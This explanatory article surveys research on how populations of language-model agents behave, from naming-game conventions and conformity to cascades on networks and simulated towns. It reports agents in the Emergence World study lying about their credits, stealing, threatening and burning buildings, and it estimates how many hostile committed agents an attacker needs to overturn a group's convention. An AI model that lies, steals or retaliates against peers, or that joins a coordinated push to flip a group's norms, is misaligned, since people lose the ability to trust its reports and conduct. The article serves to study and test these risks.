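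The difference appeared on the third move. After two failures, first playing M against Q and then Q against M, an agent chose M 84.8% of the time. After the same history with the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45.1% of the time, although the two rates would be equal if the model treated the letters alike. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, M made up 56.3% of third moves. From then on, agents meet M more often in successful rounds, which leads them to keep it, and the group tends to settle on M.

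A tester who asked one instance for its first choice would conclude that the model has no preference between Q and M. A single instance does reveal the preference if the tester thinks to give it a record of two failed rounds first.

### Four models and eleven pairs of words

The same three researchers and a fourth, Romualdo Pastor-Satorras, then varied the size of the group in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen QwQ-32B. In each game the agents chose between two words, such as "her" and "his" or "old" and "young". The eleven pairs came from earlier research on social bias. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in August 2026.

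Running so many games with live models would have required too many model answers. If a group of 10,000 took 15 population rounds to agree, one run would need 300,000 answers, and 1,000 runs would need 300 million. The researchers instead used surrogate agents, which are statistical stand-ins for the model that need little compute. A remembered round has four possible results, since the agent and its partner each chose one of two words. An agent that remembers up to five rounds can therefore have only 1,365 different records. The researchers showed the model each record and built a table of the probabilities it gave to each word. In the simulation, an agent looks up its record and draws a word according to the stored probabilities.

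The checks on this shortcut are good but few. Flint and colleagues compared the simulations with live play in three of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, using 50 live runs at each group size for Phi-4 and 20 for Llama, and the results agreed closely. They also compared the table for one of Phi-4's word pairs with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 records. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about three. The shortcut works because the game is restricted enough that every possible history can be listed. That would be impossible for agents that exchange free text, because they could have an unlimited number of histories.

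Each experiment compared an individual bias with a group bias. The individual bias is the probability that an agent with an empty record picks a given word. The group bias is the share of 1,000 runs in which the whole group ended up using that word. With 24 agents, the two often disagreed:

- **Amplified:** Llama and GPT-4o agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and their groups settled on "Mexican" more often than that lean would suggest.
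- **Created:** Agents of both models were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- **Reversed:** Agents of both models leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but their groups favoured "gay".

Group behavior also differed by model. For each word pair, Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time. Individual GPT-4o and Qwen agents were both close to neutral, but GPT-4o groups showed only mild preferences, while those of Qwen groups ranged from weak to strong. All four models had nearly the same individual bias between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her" and GPT-4o and Llama groups on "his". Models that behave alike when tested as single agents can therefore produce opposite outcomes in groups.

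As a baseline, Flint and colleagues predicted group behavior by putting the measured individual bias into the standard theory of the naming game, which assumes that an agent's bias never changes. Phi-4's groups came closest to the prediction but still departed strongly from it for five of the eleven pairs. The theory leaves out how an agent's choice changes with its memory, and the Q and M preference arose from that change.

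### From two agents to about 10,000

For every model and pair of words, one word won a larger share of the runs as the group grew. Beyond some group size, which varied greatly, that word won every run in which the group reached agreement. Flint and colleagues call it the strong word.

| Model | Words | What changed with group size |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | short, tall | The outcome was already certain with 2 agents |
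| Llama 3.1 70B | straight, gay | One agent leaned towards "straight"; only groups of 6 or more favoured "gay" |
| GPT-4o | White, African | "African" won 63%, 72%, 98% and finally 100% of runs at four increasing sizes |
| Qwen QwQ-32B | Black, White | Chance still affected the outcome in groups of up to about 10,000 |

Two competing processes determine which word a group agrees on. In a small group, a few lucky matches early on can put the same word into nearly every agent's memory, and the group agrees within a few population rounds. That word is usually one that agents already favoured on their first move, so small groups tend to follow the bias of individual agents. In a large group, a few matches reach only a small part of the population. Most agents collect a mixture of successes and failures, and the winning word depends on how the model responds to that mixture. This fits the Llama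 reversal, in which first moves favoured "straight" but larger groups moved towards "gay".

A simplified calculation shows why larger groups also have more certain outcomes. Suppose each agent independently picks M with a probability of 56.3%, the average from the third move of the Q and M game. More agents will pick Q than M about 20% of the time in a group of 24, about 3% of the time in a group of 200, and about once in 40,000 tries in a group of 1,000. The real game is more complicated because each agent's choice depends on the partners it has met, but the same principle applies. A slight bias that is easy to miss in one agent, and that chance can outweigh in a small group, decides the result in a large one.

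Flint and colleagues also calculated the outcome for an infinitely large group with a mean-field method, which replaces an agent's individual partners with their average. The large simulations matched this calculation. The pattern has exceptions, including two pairs of words for which large Llama groups often failed to agree at all.

Calvert (2023), in *Critical Numerosity in Collective Behavior*, proved that adding one member can change how a group behaves even if no member knows the group's size. In the model, points on a three-dimensional grid move a few at a time, and each must land next to another point. If ten points move at every step, a group of 21 keeps drawing back together however far it has spread, but a group of 22 eventually splits into clusters that drift apart permanently. A cluster needs at least 11 points to survive, since one step could move every point in a smaller one,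 and 22 is the smallest number that can form two such clusters. The naming game has no threshold this sharp. For GPT-4o's "White" and "African", the odds shifted gradually as the group grew.

### The minority needed to change a convention

Once a group has agreed on a word, it usually keeps using it. Experimenters can measure how firmly the group holds to that word by replacing some members with committed agents, which always use the same alternative word. If too few members are replaced, most of the group keeps the old word, but above a certain share everyone switches. In laboratory experiments with people, that share was about 25%.

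Flint Ashery and colleagues found that the share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied much more widely among language models. A single agent (2%) was enough in one case with Llama 3 groups of 48, while one convention in Llama 2 groups of 24 took 67% to overturn. The share depended on the model and on which of the two words the group was already using. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker word abandoned it without any committed agents.

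These measurements came from groups of 24 or 48, and theorists had generally assumed that the necessary share does not depend on group size. In *Indirect tipping* (September 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested this assumption on four other models, including small versions of Qwen and Llama. They started each simulated group in full agreement, then searched for the smallest share of committed agents, to the nearest percentage point, that would convert the rest within 1,000 population rounds.

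The share depended on group size. In small groups it could vary substantially between runs, because the agents' memories were so similar that a few chance events could move them all. As the groups grew, the share rose or fell, depending on the model and the words, and above a certain size it stabilized.

A test on a small group can overestimate or underestimate the share of agents that must be hostile to change the others' behaviour in a larger group. If the share is 30% in a group of 24, it could be 40% or 15% among 10,000 agents. Once the share stops changing with group size, the number of hostile agents needed grows in proportion to the group. If it stabilises at 15%, an attacker needs 1,500 agents out of 10,000 and 15,000 out of 100,000.

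### When a larger group teaches nothing new

If an outcome stops changing above 500 agents, a developer can test 500 agents to learn what that outcome would be with 50,000, at about a hundredth of the cost.

Nobody knows beforehand how many agents a test needs. Llama needed 2 agents for "short" and "tall", and Qwen needed about 10,000 for "Black" and "White". Even for one model, a group large enough to answer one question may be too small to answer another. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiments, groups of 24 were large enough to show that agents would agree on a letter, but not to determine which letter they would choose.

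Testing groups of several sizes, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300 agents, is better than testing one size. An August 2026 announcement by City St George's, the London university where two of the researchers work, recommends this: "you have to sweep the range". But a tester who stops when the results no longer change may stop too early, because the results can change again in larger groups. A tester who stopped at five Llama agents would have missed the reversal from "straight" to "gay", which began at six.

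The number of runs matters too. If all 20 runs of a group end on the same word, the other word could still have up to about a 14% chance of winning each run, at 95% confidence. If 1,000 runs all end on the same word, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%. With live models, 1,000 runs are expensive for all but the smallest groups, so a tester who uses them may be unable to tell a nearly certain outcome from a certain one.

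### Tasks in which size keeps mattering

The naming game's results settle more easily because each agent plays about twice per population round, against one partner at a time, however many agents join. A new agent adds a possible partner without interfering with the others. In the retry example, by contrast, each agent added to the overloaded service made things worse for all the others, and adding agents kept having an effect until the service failed completely.

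Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, varied the number of agents in tasks where agents move on a shared grid and see only nearby squares. Groups of 16 did better than groups of 8 at pushing a heavy obstacle away from an exit, since more agents can push harder. Larger groups did worse at collecting food, probably because the agents blocked one another. Groups of 12 did best at chasing prey, so a test of only 8 and 12 agents would have missed the decline at 16. The groups were small, and the study's main comparisons used only five runs for each model and task, so the exact peak may not be reliable. But the pattern is what one would expect when agents help one another up to a point and then get in the way.

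The number of agents can also matter when they argue. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tested an agent that makes a decision on behalf of a group while other agents try to mislead it. The agent became less accurate as the number of misleading agents rose and when their arguments were longer. In a naming game, an agent meets one partner at a time, so the number of opponents affects it only through its record of past rounds. An agent that reads everyone's arguments at once is affected by the number directly, and more agents also give it more text to read.

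The shared medium therefore partly determines whether a group's behaviour stops changing once the group reaches some size. A tester can ask in advance whether each new agent uses up something the others need, such as space, capacity or room in another agent's context. If so, the tester can infer little about 50,000 agents from a result with 500, even if the results at 300 and 500 were the same.

### How far the results reach

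Agents in the naming game lack almost all the abilities that make real agents useful. They choose between two words of equal value, and can't explain, bargain, refuse or act on anything outside the game. Real choices usually differ in value, and an agent with a good reason to prefer one option might not follow its partners so readily. The bias in these experiments is also only a mismatch between individual preferences and the group's choice. As City St George's notes, it does not measure a departure from human values, and agreeing on a word such as "tall" harms nobody.

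Each group in Flint and colleagues' experiments used a single model, and any two agents were equally likely to meet. Deployed agents come from several companies and mostly deal with a few regular partners. The experiments don't show what mixing models would do. It could weaken a shared preference, because Qwen's groups preferred "her" where GPT-4o's preferred "his", or it could let the model that responds more strongly to mixed records set the convention for everyone.

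The prompts may also matter. To avoid triggering safety training, the researchers described the model as an outside observer advising "Player 1", and they told it that the player had a single partner for 100 rounds. The model also had to give its answer before its reasons, which made the probabilities easy to read off. But current agents often reason at length before they act, and may respond differently to the same record.

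The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the sizes in the table almost certainly don't apply to models that companies release now. The mechanism seems more likely to apply to newer models, because it appeared in all four models that Flint and colleagues tried and can occur even when a model makes no mistakes. The model only has to treat two options slightly differently when it responds to past rounds. If a newer model treated them exactly alike, the group would have no difference to amplify, but a developer could establish that only by testing the model's responses to many different records of past rounds.

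## Predicting a group from one agent's measured responses

In the naming game, the word a group settled on depended on how each agent responded to its partners' choices. A tester can measure these responses in one instance by describing a social situation in the prompt, then calculate what a population of these agents would do. Flint and colleagues did this for the naming game, and their method is the strongest argument for studying one model at a time.

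The method first measures an agent's *response function*, which is the probability that it takes an action given what it sees others doing. It then makes a *mean-field prediction* by calculating the group's outcome from that function and the average behaviour of an agent's neighbours. The footbridge engineers similarly measured the average push of a London walker and used it to calculate a limit for Singapore.

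The engineers needed crowds of volunteers to measure that push. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that a language model is much easier to measure than people are. A tester can change one detail of the situation at a time and repeat the same question thousands of times. People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, but a model given the same prompt in a test and in a population has the same probability of giving each answer.

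### Following the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly agents follow a majority. They showed an agent a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the opinion each one supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters such as k and z. The agent had no memory, and the prompt did not ask it to agree with anyone.

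Let m be the lead of the first opinion, meaning the share of agents that support it minus the share that support the other. If 75% support the first opinion and 25% the second, m is 0.5. The probability that an agent chooses the first opinion was close to

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. An agent with a β of 0 is equally likely to choose either option, and one with a very large β always joins the majority. The formula fitted all ten of the GPT, Claude and Llama models except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

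If m is 0, the formula gives 50% for every β. In an ordinary test the model sees no peers, so it has no majority to follow, and a β of 0.8 looks the same as a β of 1.5.

In a group, the two models behave very differently. Suppose 60% of a large group supports one opinion, so m is 0.2. An agent with a β of 0.8 chooses that opinion 58% of the time. As agents update one by one, support falls from 60% towards 58%, which weakens the pull on the next agents, and the group drifts back to an even split. An agent with a β of 1.5 chooses the majority opinion 65% of the time, so support grows. It stops growing when the lead reproduces itself:

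m = tanh(β × m)

For a β of 0.8, the only solution is 0. For a β of 1.5, the solution is about 0.86, so 93% of the agents support the same opinion. The behaviour changes at a β of 1.

A tester can tell these models apart by showing one instance of each a group with a majority opinion and measuring how often it chooses that opinion. With a 60–40 split, the two rates differ by only seven percentage points, and detecting the difference reliably takes several hundred queries of each model. With a 75–25 split, the rates are 69% and 82%, and fewer than 200 queries of each model are enough.

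### How large a group can agree

A β above 1 does not guarantee complete agreement. Even when every other agent agrees, an agent still picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), or 5% for a β of 1.5. At that rate, two or three agents in a group of 50 would dissent at any time. The expected number of dissenters is below one only if β is more than half the natural logarithm of the group's size. De Marzo and colleagues derive this threshold, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

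For most models, β also fell as the list of agents grew longer, even though larger groups need a stronger tendency to follow the majority. De Marzo and colleagues call the size at which β drops to the threshold the critical group size. It is like the footbridge's critical number, except that a group larger than this stops reaching agreement. They estimated it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The estimate for GPT-4 Turbo had little direct confirmation, since they ran only one full simulation with 1,000 agents.

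The experiment is deliberately simple. It leaves out correct answers, memory, rewards and practical consequences, among other things, according to ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to*. De Marzo told the magazine that the results don't show that agents can work together on complex tasks.

### Whether the limit comes from reading a list

Itkin (2026) argues in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* that the critical group size reflects how well a model reads a long list. Itkin gave the same prompt to six models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, both newer reasoning models, followed even narrow majorities at every group size, so their groups had no critical size. DeepSeek's β stayed near 1.9. For GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, β fell as the list grew.

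Itkin then added a sentence to the prompt stating how many agents supported each opinion. GPT-4o's β stopped declining, and its calculated critical group size became infinite. DeepSeek's β, which had not declined before, did not change. This is good evidence that the limit came from how the agent got its information about the group, not from a general weakening of social influence in large groups.

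It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o can't count. De Marzo and colleagues found no major difference in simple counting tasks as the list grew longer. In a test by Itkin, GPT-4o had to say only which opinion was more common, and its answers did not get worse with longer lists either. The model may be able to count a long list when asked to, but fail to do so carefully when asked for its opinion.

Either way, β depends on the prompt as well as the model. A platform could remove the limit on a group's agreement by showing a total next to the list. A tester who measured β with a display different from the platform's would get the wrong critical number.

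The two sets of numbers are not directly comparable because Itkin puts the limit where β falls to 1, not at the higher threshold for complete agreement. Itkin estimates a limit of about 900 agents for GPT-4o, while De Marzo and colleagues estimated 80. Itkin acknowledges that the measurements overstate β in small groups and does not claim that the exact sizes are right.

### Groups that settle against their members' preference

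Most real choices are not between meaningless letters. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, added a term h for the agent's own preference:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × (m + h)) + 1]

If an agent sees no majority, its response depends only on the product β × h. Testing an agent alone therefore cannot distinguish a strong conformist with a weak preference (large β, small h) from a weak conformist with a strong preference (small β, large h).

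Suppose one model has a β of 1 and an h of 0.3, and another has a β of 3 and an h of 0.1. With no majority in view, both pick the favoured opinion 65% of the time. If a large group of each model starts with every agent holding the other opinion, the first group shifts until about 90% support the favoured opinion. In the second group, more than 99% continue to hold the other opinion, because the pull of the majority outweighs their preference. Testing one instance of each model with several different majorities would distinguish the two models, because it measures β and h separately.

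De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues measured how nine models responded to 100 pairs of opinions, and calculated which groups could get stuck in this way. They calculated that more than 60% of the pairs could trap groups of Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30% could trap ChatGPT groups. They tested this on 20 random pairs per model by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The calculation correctly predicted for which pairs the groups would stay there and for which they would return to the favoured side.

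They also tested whether a temporary attack could have a lasting effect. They started with 50 Gemma agents that favoured "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" and added 35 agents that always supported "biological sex classification". The group switched, and it did not switch back when they removed the 35. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. The researchers call the stuck groups misaligned, meaning only that they have settled against the preference they show from a balanced start.

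### A post that spreads through a network

In all these experiments, each agent saw the whole group. Deployed agents usually see only a few others, such as the accounts they follow, and some see many more than the rest. Baumann and Starnini tested whether one agent's responses still predict the group under these conditions.

The simulation has 1,000 agents on a social network, each running on Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. A few randomly chosen agents start by sharing a post. Any other agent sees the post once one of its contacts has shared it. The prompt describes the agent as a social media user that tries to maximise engagement, quotes the post, and states that m of the k peers it follows support it. The agent answers yes or no to sharing the post. If it declines, it decides again each time another contact shares, with no memory of its earlier answers. Agents cannot undo a share,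 and the process ends after a round with no new sharers.

There were three kinds of network. Two had random links, averaging two contacts per agent in one and five in the other. In the third, each new agent linked to three existing ones, which produces a few hubs with many contacts. Most agents there had three to five contacts, and the best connected had 155. The four posts were "Migration must be limited", "Migration must be stopped", "The police should be defunded" and "Everybody should have the right to own a gun". For almost every combination of post and network, the researchers ran 100 simulations at each of 12 starting shares, with a live model making every decision.

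Separately, they measured the response function f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They asked the model 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, using 147 values of k from 1 to 155. This took about two million queries per post.

An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on its number of contacts as well as the fraction of them that had shared it. When 20% of contacts had shared, an agent with 10 contacts shared with a probability of at most 0.01, while an agent with 100 contacts did so with a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. Agents with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share once about 30% of their contacts had done so. For agents with 152 contacts, this happened at about 10%.

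The content of the post mattered most when an agent had few contacts. If one of three contacts had shared the post, an agent shared the gun post with a probability of 0.82 and each of the other three posts with a probability of at most 0.23. Agents with many contacts responded similarly to all four posts.

### From one decision to a thousand agents

An agent may face the same post several times, so the calculation needs the probability that it has shared by the time m of its contacts have:

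F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)]

For example, if an agent shares with probability 0.05 at the first exposure, 0.10 at the second and 0.20 at the third, the probability that it declines all three times is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68. The probability that it shares by the third exposure is therefore 0.32.

The mean-field step then finds q, the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared:

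q = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀) × Σ qₖ × A(k, q)

Here ρ₀ is the share of agents that started the cascade, and qₖ is the probability that the agent at the end of the link has k contacts. A(k, q) is the probability that such an agent shares if each of its other k − 1 contacts has shared with probability q. It is calculated by averaging F over the possible numbers of sharing contacts. The calculation leaves out the contact at the near end of the link so that it doesn't count that contact's influence on itself.

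A simplified case shows how this produces a tipping point. Suppose every agent has 10 contacts and shares once three of them have. If 10% of the agents start the cascade, q begins at 0.10. The probability that at least three of an agent's nine other contacts have shared is then 0.053, which raises q to 0.148. Repeating the step gives 0.22, then 0.39, and soon everyone has shared. If only 5% start it, q stops rising at 0.07, and about 8% of the agents end up sharing.

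The full calculation with the measured responses gave the following shares of starters needed for a post to reach half of the agents:

| Post | Average of 2 contacts | Average of 5 contacts | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration must be limited | 21% | 10% | 6% |
| Migration must be stopped | Not reached with up to 30% | 21% | 13% |
| The police should be defunded | 19% | 14% | 10% |
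| The right to own a gun | 1.6% | 6% | 4% |

The live simulations followed these predictions closely, including the points at which the posts began to spread widely. The police post, and to a lesser extent "Migration must be limited", spread slightly earlier than predicted. Baumann and Starnini don't explain this gap. Each measured probability has a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, which may account for some of it.

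Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that a close match should be expected here. The agents have no memory and see only the post, m and k, so the measured response covers everything that can affect a decision. The experiment shows that the calculation is sound when the tester has measured everything relevant, but not how often testers manage this with deployed agents.

### Leaving out the number of contacts

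To find out how much the number of contacts matters, Baumann and Starnini repeated the prediction with response curves that didn't depend on it. One version averaged the curves over all the numbers of contacts in the network. In the network with hubs, this version predicted that every post would take off from 1% of the agents or fewer, but the true shares were between 4% and 13%. For "Migration must be stopped", a tester would have expected about 10 starters out of 1,000 to be enough, but it took about 133.

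Using the average can also make the prediction too low. On the sparsest network, an agent with one sharing contact out of three had a 45% chance of sharing the gun post according to the average, but the measured figure was 82%. The prediction therefore missed the cascade and, at its worst, underestimated the number of agents sharing the post by about half of all the agents.

This average is a rather harsh comparison because it gives every number of contacts the same weight. In the network with hubs, the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts accounted for 94% of the average. Baumann and Starnini also weighted the curves by how many agents had each number of contacts, and by how often a cascade reached those agents. Over all posts and networks, these weightings reduced the average error in the final share of agents from 14 percentage points to 9 and 8, respectively. The error was at least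 about 3 points for every combination of post and network.

The testers also tried a response measured in one large group, where an agent saw 155 others, to mimic the measurements of De Marzo and colleagues. They applied this response to every agent, and two reasonable ways of matching agents to it gave opposite predictions. When they matched agents by the fraction of contacts that had shared a post, every post spread widely on every network, even from the smallest starting share tried, 0.5%. When they matched them by the number of contacts that had shared it, no post spread noticeably beyond its starters.

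Baumann and Starnini worked out the error mathematically and found that it depends on which situations the cascade passes through, so a correction factor would not solve the problem. On the same network, the error differed by a factor of about two between posts whose responses depended about equally strongly on the number of contacts.

Errors also grow near the tipping point, so predictions of whether a post will spread are least reliable there. If each extra sharing link leads on average to 0.5 further ones, a small error in the response that adds one wrong link produces two in total (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2). If each link leads to 0.9 further ones, the same error produces ten wrong links in total.

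### What the tester has to know about the agents

The method works if the tester knows how the agents are connected and everything they respond to. Both are harder to know outside a simulation.

The tester must measure the response rather than assume its shape. Many theoretical models assume that misbehaviour in a population rises smoothly as the reward for it grows, which requires the agents' goals to stay varied. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a preregistered test that found no population of language models in which this assumption held. In earlier experiments with small language models, the population had either responded to the maximum or not at all. The test's result is evidence against assuming a smooth response, but not against calculations that start from a measured one.

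Memory is harder to account for, because the formula for repeated exposures treats each decision as independent. Under the formula, an agent that shares with a probability of 0.2 at each of five exposures has a 67% chance of sharing at least once. If it remembers its first answer and always repeats it, the chance is 20%. Itkin found that earlier interactions carried about 47% as much weight as the current one in DeepSeek's attitude, and that nearly all of this came from the last few interactions.

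A tester can account for a short memory by measuring the agent's response to every possible history, as Flint and colleagues did. But with two words to choose from, the number of histories roughly quadruples with each extra round the agent remembers, reaching about 1.4 million at ten rounds.

Conversation raises the same difficulty. In Baumann and Starnini's simulation, a contact could influence an agent only by being counted, but an agent that reads messages may find one contact convincing and another not. *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026) studied over 10,000 groups, usually of 32 agents with different backgrounds, that exchanged short written arguments about mathematics problems and political statements over eight rounds. A fairly simple formula, in which an agent is influenced by its own leaning and its neighbours' opinions, predicted how opinions changed on questions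 that the researchers had not used to fit it. It also worked on kinds of network not used in the fitting.

This suggests that free conversation does not make a group unpredictable. However, El and colleagues fitted the formula to opinion changes inside running groups, so their method needs data from groups. They also found that agents with the correct answer to a mathematics problem influenced others more than agents with a wrong answer did. A tester who measured only how an agent responds to the number of agreeing neighbours would miss this effect.

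### What the tester has to know about the connections

The mean-field calculation requires the share of agents that have each number of contacts. Baumann and Starnini note that the structure of real social networks is rarely known in full and keeps changing. A measurement on one network applies to another only if it covers the numbers of contacts that agents have there.

Measuring every combination of m and k takes many queries, because the number of combinations grows with the square of the largest k. Extending the measurement from 155 contacts to 1,550 would raise the number of queries per post from two million to about 200 million. A tester could measure fewer combinations and estimate the rest, but nobody has yet shown that the responses are regular enough for that.

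The calculation also assumes that few of an agent's contacts are connected to one another. Contacts are often connected in real networks, where Baumann and Starnini expect the theory to be less accurate. Their networks were artificial and contained few clusters of connected contacts.

Itkin examined a related problem, in which separate communities see different information. The simulations were based on DeepSeek's measured responses. When all agents saw the same signal, a prediction from the population's average became more accurate as agents joined. When each community received its own distorted version, adding communities reduced the error, but adding agents to existing communities did not. A prediction that treated each community separately removed most of the error. The tester therefore has to know which agents see which information, even if the number of agents is very large.

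### Mixed models, tools and updates

If a population runs on several models, the tester needs a response function for each and has to know where in the network each model's agents are. A model that runs the hubs, the agents with the most contacts, matters more than its share of the population suggests, because an agent with 50 contacts is ten times as likely to be on a randomly chosen link as an agent with five.

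If agents also respond differently to different kinds of peer, the number of measurements needed grows quickly. An agent with ten identical contacts can face 11 situations, from none of them sharing to all ten sharing. If five contacts run on one model and five on another, and the agent can tell them apart, there are 36 situations.

Tools can give an agent more to respond to. An agent editing a shared code repository responds to the state of the files, its test results and other agents' comments, and a count of contacts includes none of these. The approach can still work if agents affect one another through something simple, as in the retry example, where they did so only through the share of requests that failed. With a code repository, the tester would first have to find out which of its many features let one agent affect another.

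Finally, updating the model can make the measurements obsolete. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 Turbo agents could reach agreement in groups of up to about 1,000, while the limit for the slightly later GPT-4o was about 80. Switching from one to the other would have changed how a group of 500 behaved, even with everything else unchanged.

Most of the evidence on networks also comes from a single small model. Baumann and Starnini used one prompt and four posts, and did not test whether the unusual response to the gun post would persist after rewording. Larger models may respond less to the number of contacts, or respond to it differently. Testers can find out with the same procedure, but in a situation this detailed they would need about two million queries for each new model and each post.

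## Simulated societies of agents

When agents talk, remember and use tools, a tester can't list every situation that one of them might face. The tester can instead build an artificial world, put many live agents in it so that they create those situations for one another, and record what the group does.

### What a simulated society consists of

A typical simulation has five parts:

1. A persona for each agent, which is a short text in its prompt with a name, a job and a character.
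2. A memory, which stores the agent's past and returns some of it to the prompt.
3. A shared environment, such as a town, a market or a message board, which changes when agents act.
4. A rule for who sees what. It might show an agent everything, only the others in the same room, or only the posts that a recommendation program picks.
5. A measured outcome, such as the share of agents who heard a rumour.

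On each agent's turn, the program assembles a prompt from the agent's persona, its memories and what it can currently see. The model chooses an action, and the program updates the environment and the memories of any agents that witnessed the action.

The best-known early example is Smallville, a simulated town of 25 agents that Stanford researchers built for their 2023 project Generative Agents. In its most famous result, as Itkin recounts it, an invitation to a Valentine's party spread by word of mouth to 13 agents, and 5 attended. Later projects simulated many more agents, with more than 10,000 in AgentSociety's city and up to a million in OASIS, which imitates X and Reddit.

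Itkin estimates that one run with a thousand agents can cost tens of dollars and take tens of hours. The largest projects often save money by querying the AI model less often. AgentTorch, an epidemic model with a million agents, queries it once for each type of person and uses the same answer for everyone of that type. A simulation with a million agents may therefore represent far fewer than a million separate decisions.

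### Ten agents for fifteen days

Some newer projects run for longer instead of adding agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that the company Emergence AI ran for 15 days of real time. The paper compares this with one to seven simulated days for Smallville and four hours for Project Sid, which put agents in the game Minecraft.

The company set up five copies of the town with ten agents each. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, Google's Gemini 3 Flash or OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The fifth town mixed all four models. Every town had the same ten roles, and the agents had more than 120 tools and access to live news and New York weather.

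Each agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits. Agents started with three and could earn more when the others voted to reward their work. They could also pass laws or remove one another if 70% voted in favour. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the researchers gave the agents working tools for all three in order to create moral dilemmas.

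Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account of the study, gives these crime counts:

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 |
| Grok | 0, all dead within about four days | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within seven days | 2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 |

The GPT-5-mini town had few crimes because its agents did very little. They didn't even take the actions they needed to survive.

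Claude's record also looks less clean on lying. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search every action for lies, then checked its findings against the credit ledger. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases. In 18 of them, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the ledger showed it had some. The count overstates the number of separate lies because one plea to five agents counts as five.

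### What happened to Claude in mixed company

Two of the ten agents in the mixed town ran on Claude. One of them, Kade, threatened another agent once and stole from it twice. The other Claude agent committed no crimes. So the finding that Claude agents turned to theft and intimidation among other models is based on three acts by one agent.

According to the log, an agent called Flora, which ran on Gemini, had been setting buildings on fire for days. After Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade responded by threatening Flora and then stealing its credits. These were Kade's only three violations in 4,122 actions in the mixed town. In the Claude town, an agent with the same role took 1,826 actions and committed no violations.

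That comparison alone would be weak evidence, because an agent with Kade's violation rate in the mixed town would commit none in 1,826 actions about a quarter of the time. But the other nine agents in the Claude town also had clean records, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Nobody in the Claude town burned anyone's home, though, so the study can't show whether Claude agents would have retaliated there.

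Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift and conclude that an agent's alignment depends partly on the population around it. The log fits a simpler explanation equally well, that the model tended to retaliate from the start and the mixed town was the first setting to provoke it.

The two explanations need different tests. If Kade retaliated, a tester could find the tendency with one instance by giving it a record of two burned homes and counting how often it steals from the arsonist. If Kade had absorbed a norm, it should also have started stealing from agents that had not harmed it, but the log shows no such theft. In either case, a tester would probably not have thought to use the burned homes without the simulation.

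Akkil and colleagues also report the opposite effect in Grok agents, which broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town but in only 0.4% in the mixed one. The researchers attribute this to the influence of more peaceful neighbours. Roles may also explain the difference. The "conflict mediator" had instructions to manufacture conflict, including through physical confrontation. In the Grok town, this agent was involved in the first fight. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent had that role, and Grok agents held only three of the ten roles.

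Akkil and colleagues argue that the violations depended on the model rather than the role, because the agent in Kade's role committed far more of them on Grok than on Claude. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 114, 102 and 3 violations, so agents running the same model behaved very differently. Rotating the models through the roles over many runs would help to separate the effects of model and role.

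### The September follow-up

A second season was already running by July 2026, according to *Satya Nitta (CEO d'Emergence AI)* (2026), a Journal du Net interview. Emergence AI released the results in September. Press accounts differ on the size of the study. Bloomberg's *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days, while *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reports eight simulations.

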